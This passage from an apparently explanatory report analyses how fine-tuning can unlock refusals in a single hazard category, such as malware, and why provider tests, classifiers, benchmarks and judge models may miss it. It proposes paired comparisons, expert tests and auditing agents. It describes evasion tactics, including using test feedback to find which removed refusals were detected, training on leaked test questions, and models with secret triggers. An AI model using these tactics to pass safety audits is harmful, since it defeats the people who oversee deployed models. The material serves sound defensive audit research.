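Each of OpenAI's categories has its own pass threshold, which is stricter than a single threshold for the overall score because a model that does badly in only one category can still fail. But the illicit category covers so many acts that only a few of its test requests may concern malware. A model could then answer all the malware requests and still pass.

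Microsoft's test simulates a conversation with the fine-tuned model and measures how often the answers contain harmful content. Customers cannot change the thresholds. Microsoft says that in its general safety evaluations, one GPT-4o model generates hostile requests and another labels the answers. The test for fine-tuned models probably works similarly, because it uses the same family of risk measures. If so, the labelling model would also need instructions to look for malware to report it reliably.

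Neither company publishes how many requests it sends to a fine-tuned model, how difficult they are, how many failures it allows, or whether it compares the result with the original model's. Without these details, an outsider cannot estimate how large a loss of refusals must be for the test to detect it.

Customers learn which categories their model failed, and OpenAI suggests that they use this information to decide where the model needs retraining. The same information also shows a dishonest customer which of the removed refusals the test detected.

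The result can also change when the customer has changed nothing. In an OpenAI forum thread, *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a customer reports that a fine-tuned version of GPT-4.1 mini failed the safety test, although the same data, random seed and settings had previously produced a model that passed. The data consisted of questions about data analysis and plans for answering them. According to a reply, OpenAI had released an update to prevent the problem from recurring.

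This is one customer's account. But safety scores can vary with the random seed even when the test stays the same, as Fraser and colleagues found in their study of 150 fine-tuned versions of two models. A pass threshold that allows for this variation will also let through some models that have really lost refusals, while a stricter one will block some harmless models.

### Requests in use

The classifiers around a hosted model have their own weights, which a customer's fine-tuning doesn't change, so they can still block a harmful exchange after the model has stopped refusing.

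Suppose a model refuses 90 of 100 malware requests and a classifier catches 95% of the exchanges in which the model complies. Of the model's ten answers, an average of 0.5 reach the user. If fine-tuning reduces the refusals to 10, the model gives 90 answers and an average of 4.5 reach the user, which is nine times as many harmful answers as before. This assumes that the classifier also catches 95% of the new answers.

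A classifier also helps only with the hazards it covers. Microsoft's default filters on its Azure cloud service cover the same four kinds of harmful content as its fine-tuning checks, along with protected material and attempts by users to override a model's instructions. The filters check both requests and answers. Customers can configure them, but can't change the thresholds for deploying a fine-tuned model.

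OpenAI's classifiers, introduced with GPT-5, cover risky or suspicious activity in biology and chemistry. The company may restrict or block a user for such activity, and it can hold back an answer until further checks are complete. It identifies individual users by an ID that its customers can attach to each request, which it recommends but doesn't require. OpenAI currently can't unblock an ID, and it warns customers to stop blocked users from opening another account.

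These classifiers may not cover the models that customers can fine-tune. In June 2026, supervised fine-tuning was available for GPT-4.1 and its mini and nano versions, all older than GPT-5. OpenAI doesn't state that the classifiers apply to these models. An older model may give less useful help once it stops refusing, so this gap may matter less than it would for a current model.

None of these checks applies to someone who runs a downloaded model. The filters, tests and classifiers run on the provider's computers, and the download contains only the model. A cloud company that runs open-weight models for customers can add its own classifiers, but someone who wants to avoid them can use another computer. The developer's last opportunity to test what an attacker could do with the weights is before release, which is when OpenAI tested gpt-oss.

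### The remaining hosted services

OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning platform in stages, with a final deadline of 6 January 2027 for new training. In May 2026, it stopped accepting organisations that had never used the platform, and from 2 July it also excluded those that had not run a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days.

The resulting models may not remain available for long. In October 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and the mini versions of both would shut down on 14 January 2027, and their fine-tuned versions will shut down with them. A customer who fine-tunes GPT-4.1 just before the January training deadline could use the result for little more than a week. As of mid-November, GPT-4.1 nano was not listed among the upcoming shutdowns, so its fine-tuned versions may remain available longer, unless OpenAI had already retired it.

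Microsoft kept its service open for longer and advertised to customers that from April 2026 it would be the only company offering fine-tuning for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. It planned to continue offering fine-tuning for GPT-4o until at least the end of September, and to let customers use the fine-tuned versions until 31 March 2027. Some models that passed Microsoft's test, which has four named categories, may therefore remain in use after OpenAI has shut down those that passed its own test, which has 13.

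Databricks, a data and cloud software company, is also withdrawing a hosted fine-tuning service. Its *Foundation Model Fine-tuning (deprecated)* gives 14 August 2026 as the removal date, though customers could continue to retrain existing models. Databricks recommends moving to a general environment for training models on rented processors. If customers write their own training programs there, Databricks may have less opportunity to test each model before use than a company that controls the whole process.

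These closures reduce the number of people who can alter a hosted model, but they don't make open-weight models harder to alter. Some customers who lose a hosted service may switch to open-weight models and would then have to arrange any safety tests themselves.

### What the public benchmarks contain

Evaluators outside these companies can use public benchmarks, which differ greatly in size and subject. The table gives each benchmark's full size at its main release; later versions and subsets may be larger or smaller.

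| Benchmark | Categories | Questions or requests | Average per category | Coverage of dangerous science or hacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HEx-PHI (2023) | 11 | 330 | 30 | Malware category, but none for chemical or biological weapons |
| StrongREJECT (2024) | 6 | 313 | 52 | No separate category |
| HarmBench (2024) | 7 | 510 | 73 | One category for cybercrime and one for chemical and biological weapons and drugs |
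| JailbreakBench (2024) | 10 | 100 | 10 | Malware and hacking category, but none for chemical or biological weapons |
| SORRY-Bench (2024) | 44 | 440 | 10 | Mainly within categories for help with crimes |
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 314 | 5,694 | 18 | Narrow categories within weapons and security |
| WMDP (2024) | 3 | 3,668 | 1,223 | Specialist questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity |
| FORTRESS (2025) | 10 | 500 | 50 | Expert-written requests, including some on chemical and biological weapons |
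| SOSBench (2025) | 6 | 3,000 | 500 | Requests that draw on scientific knowledge, including chemistry and biology |

A benchmark with many categories can still have few requests for any one hazard. SORRY-Bench has more than six times as many categories as HarmBench but only about a seventh as many requests in each. AIR-Bench is large because it divides harms very finely, and its narrowest categories average 18 requests each. Kabir and Tiganj grouped these narrow categories into 16 broader ones when they used AIR-Bench to test models trained on single categories.

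A large benchmark may also test a hazard only superficially, because most general benchmarks consist of short requests that someone with no training could write. A model may refuse a blunt request to help make a weapon but answer a technical question about one difficult step in the process. The altered version of Kimi K2 answered most security requests resembling those used to alter it, but refused about half of the computer crime requests in established benchmarks.

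SOSBench and Scale AI's FORTRESS include more specialised requests. FORTRESS pairs each dangerous request with a harmless one on a related subject, which helps an evaluator distinguish a model that refuses only dangerous requests from one that refuses anything technical. FORTRESS also covers terrorism and financial crime, so only part of it concerns dangerous science.

WMDP averages more than twice as many questions per category as any other benchmark in the table, though only 408 of its questions concern chemistry. Its multiple-choice questions measure knowledge, not refusal. Microsoft uses WMDP to rank the models in its catalogue by how much dangerous knowledge they have of cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical security. Microsoft therefore has a measure for the hazards that its published fine-tuning categories leave out.

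Adding the multiple-choice benchmark WMDP to the fine-tuning checks would probably not reveal lost refusals. Epifantsev and colleagues found that small models which refuse open-ended questions about a hazard still show knowledge of it when they have to answer with a single letter. Fine-tuning could therefore remove refusals of open-ended questions and leave the WMDP score almost unchanged. To detect the loss, an evaluator would need to ask open-ended questions and record which ones the model refuses.

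### Legal duties of those who modify models

EU law places duties on some people who modify a model, but a small change like this one would almost certainly fall far below the main threshold. The AI Act puts most of its duties for general-purpose models (those that can perform a wide range of tasks) on the "provider", who develops a model or has one developed and places it on the EU market. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain when someone who modifies another company's model also becomes a provider.

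Under the basic test, a modifier counts as a provider if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, meaning risk that could have a significant effect across the EU market. The Commission uses computing power as an indication of such a change, so a modifier normally counts as a provider if the modification takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original model.

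The computation needed to train a given model grows roughly in proportion to the amount of text. Suppose a developer trained a model on 10 trillion tokens and someone else fine-tunes it on 1,000 examples of 1,000 tokens each, or one million tokens. The fine-tuning takes about a ten-millionth of the original computation. To pass the threshold, the modifier would need more than 3.3 trillion tokens. O'Brien and colleagues used 300 million tokens in their attack to teach filtered models about biology, which would still be only 0.003% of the original computation. Reinforcement fine-tuning takes more computation per example because the model writes its own answers, but not enough to close a gap this large.

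A modifier who doesn't know how much compute was used to train the original model, and cannot estimate it, uses a fixed threshold instead. The threshold is about 3.3 × 10^22 arithmetic operations for most general-purpose models and a hundred times higher for those with systemic risk. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter per token. Fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter model on one million tokens would therefore take about 4.8 × 10^16 operations, roughly 1/700,000 of the lower threshold.

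The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, so that most developers can build on existing models without heavy regulation. But the amount of computation used in fine-tuning is a poor measure of whether a model has lost its refusals, because removing them can take very little training.

A regulator could still argue that such a change significantly increases systemic risk, which is part of the European Commission's basic test. The one-third criterion is only indicative, and the Commission acknowledges that its approach may change as the technology develops. The guidelines are not legally binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can authoritatively interpret the Act. For now, a modifier who relies on the published threshold has good reason to expect no provider duties.

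With hosted fine-tuning, it is also unclear who has modified the model. The Commission decides this case by case and says that control over the weights may be an important factor. The customer supplies the training data but the hosting company keeps the weights, so a company that hosts fine-tuning of its own model might count as the modifier.

If the original model has systemic risk, its provider must test it, including with hostile requests, and reduce the risks. The European Commission does not exempt a model from this classification because of existing or planned safeguards, such as refusals. According to its *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines since 2 August 2026. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

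A person who alters a downloaded model and keeps it for private use may not be a provider, no matter how much computation they use. The Act ties the role to placing a model on the market, which involves supplying it as part of a commercial activity, even for free. Uploading the altered model to a public repository could count as placing it on the market, but the person would be a provider only if they had also changed the model significantly.

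## How can an overall refusal rate hide one unlocked category?

An overall refusal rate averages over every request in a test, so it may barely change when a model stops refusing in one hazard category. On a benchmark with 44 equal-sized categories, losing all refusals in one category lowers the overall rate by only 2.3 points. Measuring the rate separately for each category reveals this loss, but a loss that affects only part of a category can still go unnoticed unless the audit has far more requests per category than many benchmarks offer.

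### The overall rate as a weighted sum

Suppose a refusal audit covers K categories. Let r₁ to r_K be the refusal rates in those categories, and let w₁ to w_K be the share of the audit's requests that falls in each, so that the weights add up to 1. The overall refusal rate R is then

R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w_K r_K

If fine-tuning changes the rate in category k by Δr_k and leaves the others alone, all the other terms cancel when the auditor subtracts the old total from the new one:

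ΔR = w_k × Δr_k

With K equal categories, each weight is 1/K.

| Equal categories | Fall in the overall rate when one category drops from 100% to 0% | Fall when it drops from 100% to 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 9.1 points | 4.5 points |
| 44 | 2.3 points | 1.1 points |
| 314 | 0.3 points | 0.2 points |

The three rows match HEx-PHI, SORRY-Bench and AIR-Bench. Dividing harms into more categories makes a benchmark's per-category results more informative, but it makes the overall refusal rate less sensitive to any one category.

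Many benchmarks weight their categories unequally. In *SORRY-Bench*, Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024) sorted the requests in ten earlier test sets and found more than three times as many about fraud as about self-harm. In such a collection, losing all refusals on self-harm would lower the overall refusal rate less than a third as much as losing all refusals on fraud. The drop also depends on how often the model refused before fine-tuning. Most of the models that Xie's team tested already answered requests for legal advice, so further losses in that category could hardly lower the overall rate.

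Increases in refusals in other categories can also cancel out a drop in one. If refusals fall by 90 points in one of 44 equal categories and rise by 2.1 points in each of the others, the overall rate stays the same. Fine-tuning can produce such increases. When Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o mini on harmless general data through OpenAI's service, the fine-tuned copies complied with fewer unsafe requests on average than the original, probably because OpenAI had added safeguards to the process.

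During the same experiment, OpenAI warned the team that its account had been flagged for generating political campaign material, almost certainly because of one SORRY-Bench category. The team dropped that category's ten questions and continued with 430, so changes in that category could no longer affect the overall refusal rate.

### Ordinary variation between fine-tuned models

Refusal rates vary enough to hide a fall of 2.3 points. Fraser's team found a nine-point gap in compliance between copies that differed only in their random seed. Completely unlocking one category in 11, or four in 44, would change the overall rate by about as much.

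Nine points is the extreme case, from a small model that already complied with most unsafe requests. The compliance rate has less room to vary in a model that refuses nearly everything. If 440 requests are independent draws and a model complies with 5% of them, the standard error (the typical size of a chance deviation) is about one point, compared with two points at 78% compliance. The standard error of the difference between two such models is about 1.5 points, or somewhat less if both receive the same requests. Even then, an auditor could easily attribute a 2.3-point fall to chance.

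Part of the variation comes from the test itself. Fraser's team ran the benchmark five times on the same copy, with the usual randomness in word choice, and the scores differed, more so for fine-tuned copies than for the original models. An auditor can average this part out by repeating the test. The variation between training seeds is harder to deal with, because an outsider who receives one finished model cannot see how other runs of the same training would have turned out.

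An innocent customer's model may also have lost some refusals. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, the researchers fine-tuned three models on one of the general datasets that Fraser's team used. The fine-tuned models had average harmfulness scores of 0.20 to 0.30, on a scale from 0 to 1, on HEx-PHI, a benchmark with 11 categories. A model that gave fully harmful answers in one category and refused everything else would score about 0.09. An auditor who looked only at the overall score would worry more about the innocent customer's model.

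An overall refusal rate is more likely to hide an unlocked category when the test set is small. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) reports that commonly used test sets have only 100 to 500 harmful prompts. It gives the example of a test in which 75 of 150 prompts succeed. The 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from 42% to 58%, which could hide the complete unlocking of one category in 11.

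### Testing each category separately

An audit can look for an unlocked category by reporting a rate for each category and flagging any that look abnormal, but with many categories, some will look abnormal by chance. Suppose an audit makes ten requests in each of 44 categories, and an unaltered model has a 5% chance of complying with each request. The chance of three or more compliant answers in a given category is 1.2%, so an audit that flags every category with at least three would flag one or more categories in 40% of unaltered models.

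A standard solution is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the acceptable rate of false alarms by the number of tests. To keep the overall rate below 5%, each of the 44 categories is allowed a rate of 5% / 44, or about 0.11%. Three compliant answers are then too few to flag a category, but four are enough, because four or more occur by chance with a probability of 0.10%.

This rule works well when the whole category is unlocked, because a model that answers 90% of the requests in it will almost always give at least four compliant answers out of ten. When the effects are large, few results lose significance after the correction. In *Mind the GAP* (2026), a study of how models use tools, 16 of 18 comparisons remained significant.

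The rule works badly when the unlocked subject is narrower than the category. Suppose only two of the ten requests touch that subject and the model answers both. The rule then raises an alarm only if the model also answers at least two of the other eight, each with a probability of 5%. That happens about 6% of the time. The other 94% of the time, the model passes the audit even though it answered every request on the unlocked subject. The two extra answers raise overall compliance by less than half a percentage point.

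Lowering the threshold to three would raise the chance of detection to 34%, but it would also cause the many false alarms described above. Adding more requests to the test helps much more. With 100 requests in the category, 20 of them on the unlocked subject, the corrected threshold is 14 compliant answers. A model that answers all 20 will always exceed it, even though the unlocked share of the category is the same.

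### How many requests does a category need?

An auditor can work out the smallest useful number from two quantities. Let s be the share of a category's requests that touch the unlocked subject, and q the probability that the altered model answers such a request. Each request then has a probability of sq of producing a telling answer, and n requests all fail to produce one with a probability of (1 − sq)ⁿ. To see at least one with 95% probability, the auditor needs

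n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − sq)

If 5% of the requests touch the subject and the model answers 90% of those, sq is 0.045 and n is 66. Ten requests would have only a 37% chance of producing at least one answer on the subject.

| Share of requests that touch the subject | Requests needed if the model answers 90% of them | Requests needed if it answers 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2 | 5 |
| 20% | 16 | 29 |
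| 5% | 66 | 119 |
| 1% | 332 | 598 |

At 66 requests in each of 44 categories, the audit would need 2,904 requests, compared with SORRY-Bench's 440.

Even when a test finds no harmful answers, the model's true compliance rate may be above zero. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, recommends publishing an upper bound on that rate with every such result. By a long-standing rule of thumb, the bound at 95% confidence is about 3 divided by the number of requests. The exact bound is 0.57% for 520 requests and 26% for ten, so a SORRY-Bench category with no harmful answers to its ten requests could still have a true compliance rate of one in four.

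Sixty-six requests is a minimum, because it assumes that the auditor can recognise which compliant answers result from the fine-tuning. An unaltered model that complies with 5% of requests would also give about three compliant answers in 66, so someone has to read the answers and check whether the original model refused the same requests. An auditor who relies on the rate alone must distinguish 5% compliance from 9.25%, which is 4.5% from the unlocked subject plus the usual 5% on everything else. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, the auditor needs about 200 requests when testing one category chosen in advance, or about 460 when the test is one of 44 and the correction for multiple tests is applied.

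All of these calculations assume that the auditor draws each request at random from the category, that the model is equally likely to answer every request on the subject, and that whether it answers one request doesn't affect whether it answers another. The alarm thresholds also assume that an unaltered model has the same 5% chance of complying with every ordinary request. The Bonferroni correction does not require the categories to be independent.

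Real benchmarks often break these assumptions because they contain many requests written from a few templates, and a model that refuses one request from a template tends to refuse the others. Kaur uses a standard adjustment, dividing the number of requests by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of requests per template and ρ is the correlation between their results. With ten requests per template and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 1.9, so the auditor would need about 125 requests to match 66 independent ones. Kaur cautions that this is only an approximation.

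Repeated answers to the same request are even less independent, but they show how much a model's response to it varies. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave 876 harmful requests to four models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, 20 times each, under different seeds and levels of randomness. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests got more than one type of result (refusal, partial help or compliance). For one model, a single answer matched the most common result 92.5% of the time.

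Larsen recommends collecting up to ten answers per request, depending on how random the model's output is. This improves the estimate for each request in the audit but cannot make up for subjects the audit leaves out. If an auditor collects ten answers to each of ten requests, and answers to the same request have a correlation of 0.8, Kaur's adjustment reduces the 100 answers to the equivalent of about 12 independent ones.

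The categories also differ in stability. Larsen sorted the requests by keyword and found that 89% of those about copyright gave unstable results, compared with 22% of those about hacking and none of the 15 about self-harm. A single alarm threshold for all categories would therefore produce most of its false alarms in a few of them. Setting a separate threshold for each category, based on the original model's behaviour in that category, would avoid this.

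### Requests that cannot show the difference

A request helps to find an unlocked subject only if the original and altered models are likely to respond to it differently. Kaur makes this precise by comparing the probability of a harmful answer from a risky model with that from an acceptable one. If the two probabilities are equal, even at 90%, the result gives no evidence about which kind of model is being tested.

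Both models may answer a very general question about a toxin, such as one an encyclopedia article would satisfy. Neither answer shows whether the altered model would help with a difficult step that the original refuses. Adding a hundred such questions leaves s, the share of requests that touch the unlocked subject, at zero, so the formula gives no finite number of requests.

Blunt requests can have the opposite problem as tests, because a narrowly altered model may still refuse them. Larsen found that requests with obviously alarming words got slightly more consistent results, and suggests that models refuse these confidently. Beyer and colleagues describe widely used test prompts as repetitive and straightforward. An audit that uses only these prompts tests the refusals that a model is probably least likely to lose by accident.

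No sample size solves this problem. Kaur shows that a clean result on one collection of requests places no upper limit on harm from a different collection, unless something links the two. The harmful answers could all concern a topic that the test barely covers and that real users often ask about. When auditors set s to 5%, they are therefore making an assumption about their own questions, and someone who knows the subject has to check it.

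### When the judge model is wrong

The calculations so far also assume that the auditor knows which answers are compliant. In practice a judge model usually decides, and it makes two kinds of error. Its sensitivity is the share of compliant answers that it recognises as compliant, and its specificity is the share of refusals that it recognises as refusals. If the true compliance rate is c, the judge will report

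c × sensitivity + (1 − c) × (1 − specificity)

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, uses this relationship for judges that mark answers right or wrong. It implies that the measured change equals the true change multiplied by J, where J is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. If a judge is correct 90% of the time on both right and wrong answers, J is 0.8, so a true change of 2.3 points is measured as 1.8.

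Such a judge does more damage to the category alarm, because it misclassifies many refusals as help and so reports a 5% compliance rate as 14%. If the auditor keeps the threshold at four answers out of ten, the chance of a false alarm somewhere in the 44 categories rises from 4% to 83%. To bring that chance back to about 4%, the auditor has to raise the threshold to six. A model that answers both requests on an unlocked subject then sets off the alarm only 1.4% of the time, down from 6%.

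An auditor can correct these errors by solving the equation for c, as *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends, with sensitivity and specificity estimated from answers that people have labelled. The correction fails if the judge is more accurate on one model than on the other. Fiedler found that one judge had a J of only 0.09 on a Gemma model's answers to biology exam questions, but 0.38 on a Qwen model's. Assuming equal accuracy for both models could reverse the result of a comparison. A fine-tuned copy writes answers that the original never gave, so the auditor needs labelled answers from both.

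Judge accuracy also varies by subject. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) compared six judge models in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* and found them more reliable on overt harms such as violence than on advice in regulated fields such as finance. If judges are equally weak on technical subjects, an audit could miss even a completely unlocked category. For example, if a judge recognised only 30% of compliant answers about malware, a model that complied with all ten malware requests would stay below the threshold of four about 65% of the time.

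A high rate of agreement can hide this weakness. In the same study, one judge's refusal verdicts matched across six languages 99.9% of the time, but its chance-corrected reliability was zero because it gave nearly every answer the same label. A refusal audit has the same imbalance. If a model refuses 95% of requests in each of 43 categories and none in the 44th, a judge that labelled every answer a refusal would be right 93% of the time, but its J would be zero and it would miss the unlocked category.

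Studies disagree about which error is more common. *SARSteer* (2025), a study of models that process audio, had people check 500 of a judge's decisions, and they found 43 false alarms and only three misses. In every false alarm, the model had refused and then added harmless related text. In *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025), a different judge too often recorded a refusal when a model refused only in part or went on to give general information. That judge might count a model as safe if it opened with an apology and then helped.

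*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that judges did little better than chance on answers to jailbreaks, and that their accuracy varied by category. But people labelled only answers that a first judge had flagged as harmful. That sample leaves out the easy refusals, so the judges probably look worse than they would in a full audit. The study also provides little evidence about harmful answers that the first judge missed.

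A judge may also refuse to score an answer. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026), which tests a Portuguese-language model, reports that its judge, a Claude model, refused to score two of the six safety items whatever the answer was. The software averaged the other four without warning. In the ten-request example above, if the judge refused to score the two requests on the unlocked subject, all the evidence would be lost and the category would look intact. An audit report should therefore state how many answers the judge scored in each category.

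### If unlocking usually spreads

The strongest reason to keep using broad audits is that a narrow loss of refusals seems hard to produce. In the experiments on transfer between categories, training on one kind of harm usually weakened refusals for others, and *Test-Time Training Undermines Safety Guardrails* (2026) reports a similar spread when models adapt to a few examples while in use. Even if refusals fall by only five points in each of the 43 other categories, the overall rate drops by a further 4.9 points, about twice the drop from completely unlocking the target.

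Existing benchmarks are large enough to detect a change of that size. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) applies a standard formula to changes in judges' verdicts. By that formula, about 185 items give an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 5% to 10%, and SORRY-Bench has more than twice that many. The remaining difficulty is distinguishing such a fall in the refusal rate from the effects of harmless fine-tuning.

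The best documented case of selective unlocking would also have shown up in the overall refusal rate. If the six domains in each of Hadetskyi and colleagues' question sets had equal weight, their edit would have lowered Kimi K2's overall refusal rate by 38 points on their own questions and by 17 on the established benchmarks. More than half of each drop came from outside cybersecurity. An auditor who looked only at the overall rate would have known that something was wrong, but not that cybersecurity had changed most.

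How reassuring this is depends on who altered the model. A broad audit suits accidental damage and crude attacks, in which nobody tries to protect the other refusals. Someone who wants a model to pass will keep the versions with the least spillover, which a broad audit is least likely to catch. An auditor who has to consider this should test enough requests in each high-risk category to detect the narrowest loss worth finding, and use the overall rate as a first check.

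## What kind of audit would find a single unlocked category?

The most direct way to find one unlocked category is to send the same requests to the fine-tuned model and the original and see which answers changed. This is the only method with published results for a selectively unlocked model. Expert tests of severe hazards, automated auditing agents and analysis of a model's internals might find lost refusals that this comparison misses, but nobody appears to have tried them on such a model.

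### The same requests to both models

Two refusal rates don't show which answers changed, and that information can turn a doubtful result into a clear one. Suppose an auditor sends 100 malware requests to both models and gets these results:

| | Fine-tuned model refuses | Fine-tuned model answers |
|---|---|---|
| Original refuses | 82 | 8 |
| Original answers | 1 | 9 |

The original model refused 90 requests and the fine-tuned model refused 83. If the auditor treats these as two unrelated samples, the seven-point fall has a standard error of 4.8 points, and chance alone would produce a fall at least this large about 7% of the time.

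A paired test uses only the nine requests on which the models differed. If fine-tuning had no effect on refusals, each difference would be equally likely to go either way. With b changes from refusal to answer and c changes from answer to refusal, the probability of at least b changes towards answering is

P = Σ C(b + c, k) / 2^(b + c), summed over k from b to b + c

where C(b + c, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from b + c. Here b is 8 and c is 1, so P is 10/512, or about 2%. Statisticians call this the exact form of McNemar's test.

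The paired test is more sensitive because almost any model would refuse certain requests and answer certain others. Comparing two separate rates counts this variation between requests as uncertainty, as though each model had received different requests. The paired test compares the models on the same requests, so much of the variation cancels out, and the standard error in the example drops to 2.9 points.

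The published figures for Kimi K2 allow a rough version of this test. The original refused every harmful request in the question set that Hadetskyi and colleagues wrote, so every change must have been from refusal to answer. If the privacy, illegal goods, violence and misinformation domains each had 16 harmful requests, as the percentages suggest, the results are:

| Domain | Changed answers | Probability by chance |
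|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Over 90 | Almost zero |
| Privacy violation | 9 | 0.2% |
| Illegal goods | 7 | 0.8% |
| Violence | 4 | 6% |
| Misinformation | 2 | 25% |
| Explicit content | 0 | No change to test |

With six domains, the correction for multiple tests lowers the significance threshold to 0.83%. The test would flag cybersecurity, privacy and, barely, illegal goods. An auditor who didn't know the target could still have identified it as cybersecurity, which had by far the largest share of changed answers.

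The same calculation can't be done for the established benchmarks, because the team published only rates, not individual answers. On those benchmarks, the model refused 25 of 50 copyright requests before the edit and 20 after. If five refusals became answers and nothing else changed, P is 3%. If ten refusals became answers and five answers became refusals, P is 15%. Changes in both directions are likely, since the same kind of edit increased copyright refusals in some of the other models.

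Some recorded changes are noise, because a model's answers vary and judge models make mistakes. If a judge mislabels 10% of answers at random, it will record a change on 18% of the requests where nothing changed. These errors are equally likely in either direction, so they don't cause extra false alarms, but they can hide a small real effect. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, a 2026 paper, treats false positives as a substantial concern when the changes are subtle, and calls for matched prompts and statistical checks. An auditor can measure the noise by sending every request to the original model twice.

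A significant result shows that a category lost refusals, but not that the loss was selective. Harmless fine-tuning also weakens refusals, so the auditor has to compare categories. In the example, the fine-tuned model answered 8 of the 90 malware requests that the original had refused, or 9%. A similar share in every category would suggest general weakening, while a share of 1% in the other categories would suggest that the loss was specific to malware.

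*Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest comparison by category. It compares 213 publicly available fine-tuned models with their originals on 1,523 prompts in 13 categories, including 257 on cyberattacks and malware. It measures the change in each category's average harmfulness score, which can hide a loss of refusals on a narrow topic. For example, the category for violence, physical harm and weapons has 327 prompts. If ten of those concerned chemical weapons and a model went from refusing all ten to answering them fully, the average would rise by only 0.12 on a five-point scale.

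A paired comparison needs twice as many answers as a test of one model, but it saves reading time because people can concentrate on the pairs that differ. It also requires the original model, which a hosting company has. Someone who downloads an altered model may not know which version it came from.

### A few severe hazards in depth

An auditor with a fixed number of requests can test many categories lightly or a few thoroughly. Six hundred requests give about 14 per category across 44 categories, or 200 per category across three. Testing fewer categories also reduces the risk of false alarms, so the auditor can flag a category after fewer changed responses. If every change is from refusal to answer, the paired test needs ten changes to flag one of 44 categories, but only six to flag one of three. SORRY-Bench has ten requests per category, so flagging one of 44 would require the original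 model to refuse all ten and the fine-tuned model to answer all ten.

Malware, chemical weapons and biological weapons are natural choices for in-depth tests, because neither OpenAI nor Microsoft names them among the categories it tests after fine-tuning. Specialists could replace the usual blunt requests with questions about the technical steps that hold people back.

Specialists could also assess whether an answer would help, since Kabir and Tiganj found that some compliant answers do not. Because expert time is expensive, a judge model could first select the pairs of answers that differ. The specialists would still need to read a sample of the answers it classed as refusals, in case some contained technical help.

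A model unlocked only for fraud would pass an audit that tests only weapons and malware. Publishing the tests is also risky, because good questions reveal which steps are difficult and a grading guide shows what a correct answer looks like. An attacker who had the questions could also train a model to refuse those and answer everything else.

Someone therefore has to keep the tests secret. A developer can use them before release, but it would be testing its own product. A government body such as the UK's AI Security Institute could employ staff cleared to see secret material. A specialist non-profit could also hold the tests, as SecureBio did for some of the biology tests of gpt-oss. A company that hosts many customers' models may have no such staff and would need one of these organisations to run the tests.

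Test questions are easier to keep secret with open-weight models, because the testers can download the model and run it on their own computers. With a hosted model, the questions pass through the host's systems and may remain in its logs. The testers could tell the customer only whether the model passed, to avoid revealing which change they had noticed.

No published expert test appears to cover a selectively unlocked model. The altered gpt-oss model refused almost nothing, so tests of it measured ability more than selectivity. Hadetskyi's team came closer with its own security questions, but it relied on phrase matching instead of expert grading.

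### An agent that reads the training data

A company that hosts fine-tuning also has the customer's training data. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) gave such data to an auditing agent, a language model that plans its own investigation and uses software tools. Their agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. It could read the training examples or a summary of them, question both the original and the fine-tuned model, run the HEx-PHI benchmark, and write code. It ended each audit with a risk score from 0 to 10.

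The team tested the agent on eight hostile fine-tuned models and five harmless ones, auditing each 20 times. All were OpenAI models trained through the company's own service. Some of the hostile models gave harmful answers only to coded messages, or only after a secret trigger or a particular instruction. Another was trained on data that was 99% harmless. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged nothing in most of the attack datasets.

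With all its tools, the agent detected an attack in 56.2% of the audits of hostile models, at a false-alarm rate of 1%. It did much worse with fewer tools:

| Tools | Detection rate at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|
| Questions to both models | 1.4% |
| Standard benchmark | 19.4% |
| Training data | 23.1% |
| Training data, questions and a benchmark the agent could adapt | 47.7% |
| All tools | 56.2% |

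The training data helped the agent work out what would trigger the harmful behaviour. When it could question the models but not see the data, it found almost nothing. With all its tools, it detected each attack in at least some audits. It most often missed the attack whose training data were sequences of numbers generated by a misaligned model, which can pass on that model's behaviour with no visible harmful content.

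The detection rate at 1% false alarms is very sensitive to a few scores, because the harmless models received only 100 audits in total and 1% is a single false alarm. When the team removed only the ability to run code, detection at that rate fell from 56.2% to 4.2%, but at 5% false alarms it barely changed, from 60.1% to 59.5%. One or two unusual scores among the harmless models could explain the difference.

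Some false alarms had a real basis. A model trained on text in Kashmiri sometimes failed to refuse harmful requests, though its answers were not especially helpful or coherent. The agent also gave high scores to a model trained on protein data because it mistook the data for false medical information. A capable agent can get a harmless model to give a harmful answer and wrongly attribute it to the fine-tuning.

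If attacks are rare, even a low false-alarm rate means that many of the flagged models will be harmless. Suppose ten of 1,000 customers' models are hostile. At the reported rates, the agent would flag about six of these and about ten harmless ones.

An audit that examined the training data and questioned both models took several minutes and cost about $1, compared with $120 for the average fine-tuning job in the study. When another agent reviewed ten such audits and investigated further before giving a final score, it detected 49.4% of attacks with no false alarms, while a single audit with the same tools detected 5.6%.

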